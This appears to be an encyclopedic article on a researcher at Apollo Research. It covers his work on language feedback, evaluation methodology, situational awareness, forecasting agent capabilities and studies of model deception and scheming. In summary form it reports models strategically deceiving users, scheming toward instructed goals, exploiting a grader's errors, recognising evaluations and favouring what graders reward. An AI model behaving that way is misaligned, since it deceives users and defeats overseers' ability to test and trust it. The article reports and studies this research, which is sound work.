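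Researchers still value expert feedback where answers are hard to check, but they try to use less of it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use a language model as a stand-in for the expert and train a model against its scores. When the trained model starts to exploit the stand-in's mistakes, they collect new expert feedback and update the stand-in. Unlike ILF, this method doesn't require a comment on every output. For creative writing with a small Qwen model, finetuned stand-ins recovered 80% of the performance with up to 20 times fewer expert samples, but recovering all of it still took a third of the samples.

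## Evaluation research at Apollo Research

Scheurer was part of Apollo's starting team but arrived a little after the others. *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023), dated 30 May 2023, named eight starting members and listed Scheurer last, as a research scientist "joining in a few months". (One of the eight, Beren Millidge, had already left.) In a hiring post later that year, Apollo Research wrote that Scheurer and Balesni were leading the evaluation work with advice from Hobbhahn, and that it hoped to hire two to four more people for this work. Apollo's current page shows eight people, and only Hobbhahn is titled co-founder.

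### The first agenda

The new organisation wanted to detect strategic deception, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims and hides this from the people overseeing it. The founders thought that many paths to catastrophe would involve such deception. They also expected good detection to help researchers check whether a safety method had worked and to give lawmakers concrete failures to examine.

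Because deception is hard to test for directly, the team planned to break it into component abilities and test each one. A model that deceives strategically needs goals, the ability to work out what would serve them, and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. The hiring post also lists stable preferences that extend beyond the immediate task and certain ways of applying what the model has learned to new situations. The team would then track how these abilities grew as models improved. A low score on any one of them would be some reassurance, though high scores on all of them would show only that a model had the components of deception.

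In the comments under the announcement, Hobbhahn said the team would first give a model a lot of help, through prompts and finetuning, to see whether it had any of the components of deception. It would next do the same for deception as a whole, then gradually remove the help to see whether the deception persisted. The team would only then study which kinds of training make models more deceptive. The order makes sense because, as the commenter Lukas Finnveden pointed out, a model that doesn't deceive anyone may be either unwilling or unable to, and researchers can't tell which by testing its inclinations unless they also test its abilities.

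Apollo's programme was narrower than that of ARC Evals, now called METR, which was studying a wide range of dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves or acquiring resources, in AI models. Apollo's was also meant to go deeper. Half of its agenda was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, because Hobbhahn and colleagues expected that sufficiently capable models would eventually fool every behavioural test. They thought evaluators would also need some access to the models' internals.

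### Is the testing itself dangerous?

Evaluators who finetune a model to bring out deception might accidentally create a dangerous one, or publish what amounts to a blueprint for others. Hobbhahn and colleagues accepted that this was plausible. They argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to do the serious damage they worried about, so the information was worth the risk for now, and they would reassess regularly. They also planned to work in controlled settings and mostly test the narrower abilities that deception requires, which are less dangerous on their own. They compared this to showing that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but can't build one. They did not rule out testing for deception directly if that turned out to be the best strategy.

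The first answer gets weaker with every new model. Another commenter, Jordan Taylor, agreed with the trade-off as it stood but wanted the team to commit in advance to conditions for changing course. The announcement includes a promise to reassess but no such conditions.

Apollo's interpretability team shared none of its work for the first six months because it feared helping others build more capable models. In its one-year report, Apollo Research (2024) wrote that the lack of outside feedback had been a bigger drawback than it expected, and that it was unsure whether the decision not to share had been right.

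### Two posts on method

Apollo published two posts in January 2024 about how to evaluate models. Hobbhahn led and drafted *A Starter Guide For Evals*, and Scheurer was one of four colleagues who gave feedback. Apollo's website lists no author for *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’*, so it is safer to read it as Apollo's position than as Scheurer's.

The guide distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking, which people often confuse. In red-teaming, the tester tries one input after another to get the model to show a particular behaviour, such as manipulating a user. Success shows that the behaviour exists but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. Benchmarking estimates that frequency on a fixed set of cases. The people designing the benchmark should interact with the model as little as possible, or they will fit the test to one model's quirks.

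The guide similarly distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A powerful model might be able to design a pandemic virus and yet never do so. A behavioural test of either covers only a small part of what users might type, so the guide advises against making confident statements based on such tests alone. It also recommends a lot of informal experimenting with models and suggests techniques to try, including learning from language feedback, which Scheurer had researched earlier.

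The second post is more critical of the field, arguing mainly that results depend too much on how the tester words the question. It cites research in which subtle formatting changes moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and a report from Anthropic that changing "(A)" to "(1)" in a multiple-choice test could shift accuracy by about 5 points.

This is a particular problem for safety tests, which often try to establish the most a model can do, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt. The post's example is MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 with a new prompting technique. When both models instead answered each question 32 times and took the majority answer, GPT-4 was ahead. Days later Microsoft narrowly beat Gemini Ultra's record with another technique, so the earlier scores were not the limit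 of what these models could do.

Apollo wanted evaluation to mature as aviation had, from pioneers trying to get off the ground, through informal agreement on good practice, to formal standards that could support laws. A mature field would be able to answer these questions about any test:

- What exactly does it measure, and do experts agree that this is a good way to measure it?
- How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover?
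- Do the results hold under different conditions?
- Does a rerun give the same result?
- Does it support a statistical guarantee, such as a bad outcome in fewer than 1 in 10,000 normal uses?
- How well do results on today's systems predict those of future ones?

The guarantee is hard to get. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, this drops below 5% only after about 30,000 trials. The trials would also have to resemble normal use, which is harder to achieve, and this condition would not hold if the model recognised a test and behaved differently.

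### Objections to a "science of evals"

Readers of the forum version, *We need a science of evals*, questioned the comparison with aircraft. An engineer has to show that a plane can do at least a certain amount, such as fly a given distance safely, but a safety evaluator often wants to show that a model can't do more than a certain amount. The second is much harder because it means ruling out every method of getting the model to exceed that limit. One reader added that planes are safe partly because people fly them only in conditions that engineers have tested, and suggested similarly restricting where AI systems operate.

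The same reader doubted that policymakers need upper limits at all, because if a model is dangerous, a skilled team will probably find a frightening demonstration, and that should be enough to prompt action. Someone defending the post replied that people will treat a lack of bad results as proof of safety even if the testers warn them not to, especially when a company may release a model only after it passes. Such results will therefore influence decisions anyway, so it is better to know how much they show. This seems right, although it doesn't show that firm upper limits are achievable, and the defender conceded that they might not be.

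A more technical objection was that finetuning a model on a moderate number of similar questions would remove most of its sensitivity to wording. The reply didn't dispute this but asked for a general rule about when finetuning works. It also pointed out that some users can prompt a model but not finetune it, so it is still worth knowing how hard it is to get a behaviour by prompting alone.

The post contained one proposal for a new measure, the amount of computation needed to make a model misbehave. Testers can search for harmful prompts, train another model to find them, or interfere with the network's internal activity. The number of steps can't be compared across these methods, but the amount of computation can. A developer could then state how much computation a model withstood under the most efficient known attack. The commenter who explained this admitted that someone might always discover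 a more efficient attack, so the figure could be used to compare models but would not guarantee anything.

Researchers outside AI safety had a different reservation. The newsletter *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) supported the overall message but warned of the risk of repeating existing work. The post does acknowledge earlier work on benchmarks and fairness.

According to Apollo Research's *An opinionated evals reading list*, the organization's evaluators also tested another group's new methods for estimating how likely an AI agent is to succeed at a task. They found the estimates poorly calibrated, though they considered the group's paper the best all-round introduction to the subject.

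### Situational awareness

Scheurer co-wrote the Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), a benchmark for situational awareness, which was one of the component abilities in Apollo's first agenda. Rudolf Laine led the project, a collaboration with researchers from Owain Evans's group. Evans was also an official adviser to Apollo by April 2024.

Apollo treats situational awareness as a precursor of scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, because a model is unlikely to be able to plan around overseers it cannot detect. The same ability undermines the tests, since a model that detects a test can behave well until the test ends. In March 2025, Apollo Research found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognized when it was in an alignment evaluation. In autumn 2026, Hobbhahn warned the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned models were getting worse.

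### Forecasting what agents will be able to do

Scheurer's other measurement study addresses the last question on Apollo's list, how to predict the results of future systems. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting the performance of agents, which are language models with software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. Govind Pimpale and Axel Højmark did the work in the MATS mentoring programme. Scheurer had the original idea, drew up the first roadmap and supervised the project with Hobbhahn.

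The methods start from either a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. From there they take one of three routes to a benchmark score:

| Route | From release date | From training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | date → benchmark | computation → benchmark |
| Through general performance | date → PC-1 → benchmark | computation → PC-1 → benchmark |
| Through human preference | date → Elo → benchmark | computation → Elo → benchmark |

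PC-1 is the first principal component of a model's scores on many benchmarks, the single number that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Elo is a rating system from chess. People compare the answers of two unnamed models, and the ratings are set so that the expected share of wins for model A over model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

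Using a general score as an intermediate step is useful because many models have one, while few have results on a new and expensive agent benchmark. The forecaster can fit the trend in general scores over time on the larger group of models, and use the smaller group only to estimate how those scores relate to benchmark results.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested the methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard, fitting them to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. For the real forecast they chose the method that goes from release date through Elo, which had performed competitively. It is also practical because companies always announce when they release a model but often keep the training computation secret. However, the leaderboard mostly tests how well models answer questions, so the backtest is weaker evidence about agents.

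They made two forecasts for the beginning of 2026 on each of three benchmarks, covering software, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. One was for agents with simple supporting software and little tuning, the other for agents whose builders had optimised the tools and prompts. On SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix real problems in existing code, they predicted success rates of 54% for the simpler agents and 87% for the optimised ones. Their method did not account for the recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering, so some of the team thought the estimates were too low.

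The higher forecast for this benchmark was somewhat too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below it. That score is far above the 54% forecast, but how badly that forecast missed depends on how much tuning one thinks went into Anthropic's set-up. The higher forecast's error of about six points is respectable for a method that extrapolates from release dates, though this is one of three benchmarks.

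A percentage score also becomes less informative as it approaches 100, so it may not show how quickly agents are improving on longer tasks. METR instead measures tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who works at METR found that predictions about software engineering made on 14 January 2026 were already much too conservative a month later.

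### Deception and scheming

At the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Apollo demonstrated that language models can strategically deceive their users when put under pressure. Scheurer co-wrote the study behind the demonstration, which the BBC and Bloomberg covered, according to Apollo. He also co-wrote a 2024 study that Apollo says provided the first evidence that frontier models, the most advanced of their time, can scheme in pursuit of a goal they find in their instructions. In 2025 he contributed to a joint study with OpenAI of training meant to make models scheme less.

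With these studies, Apollo moved partway down Hobbhahn's 2023 list, from whether models can deceive towards what makes them do it. Apollo had found the latter question difficult. It had begun a project to show, from start to finish, how training a model only on the outcomes of its actions could make it deceptive, but by May 2024 it had narrowed the project to a small part of the original question.

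### Changes at Apollo and his present role

The evaluation team that Scheurer and Balesni had started grew to eleven people. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, a job advertisement online in October 2025, names both and says that Hobbhahn managed the team while its members led individual projects. Apollo Research (2024) had already reported expanded partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and new ones with Amazon and Microsoft.

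In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, an organisation that provides legal and financial administration, to become a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its legal form. Apollo cited growing demand for its research and evaluations and set up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents.

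The founders had considered such a step in 2023 and were wary of it. They wrote that they would ideally rely entirely on philanthropic or public money, and that trying to maximise profit from audits would create perverse incentives. An auditor who depends on developers for business has a reason not to upset them. To address this, Apollo added governance rules in 2026 that were meant to hold the company to its mission.

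By May, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), its research agenda had also moved from scheming evaluations to a "Science of Scheming", the study of whether and how scheming will arise in future systems as models become more aware of their situation and train on longer tasks. One of its questions is whether training against misaligned preferences will fail. A paper from July found that the reinforcement learning that developers use in production makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. Apollo still planned better evaluations for its work with the large developers. In November it described a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months examining training, evaluations and internal use at OpenAI, with much closer access than outside testers normally get.

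In late November 2026, Scheurer was a Member of Technical Staff in Apollo's Science group, where Alexander Meinke, a colleague from the old evaluation team, was Head of Research. Scheurer's title doesn't specify his projects, and a web search found no 2026 paper with his name on it, though one may exist.
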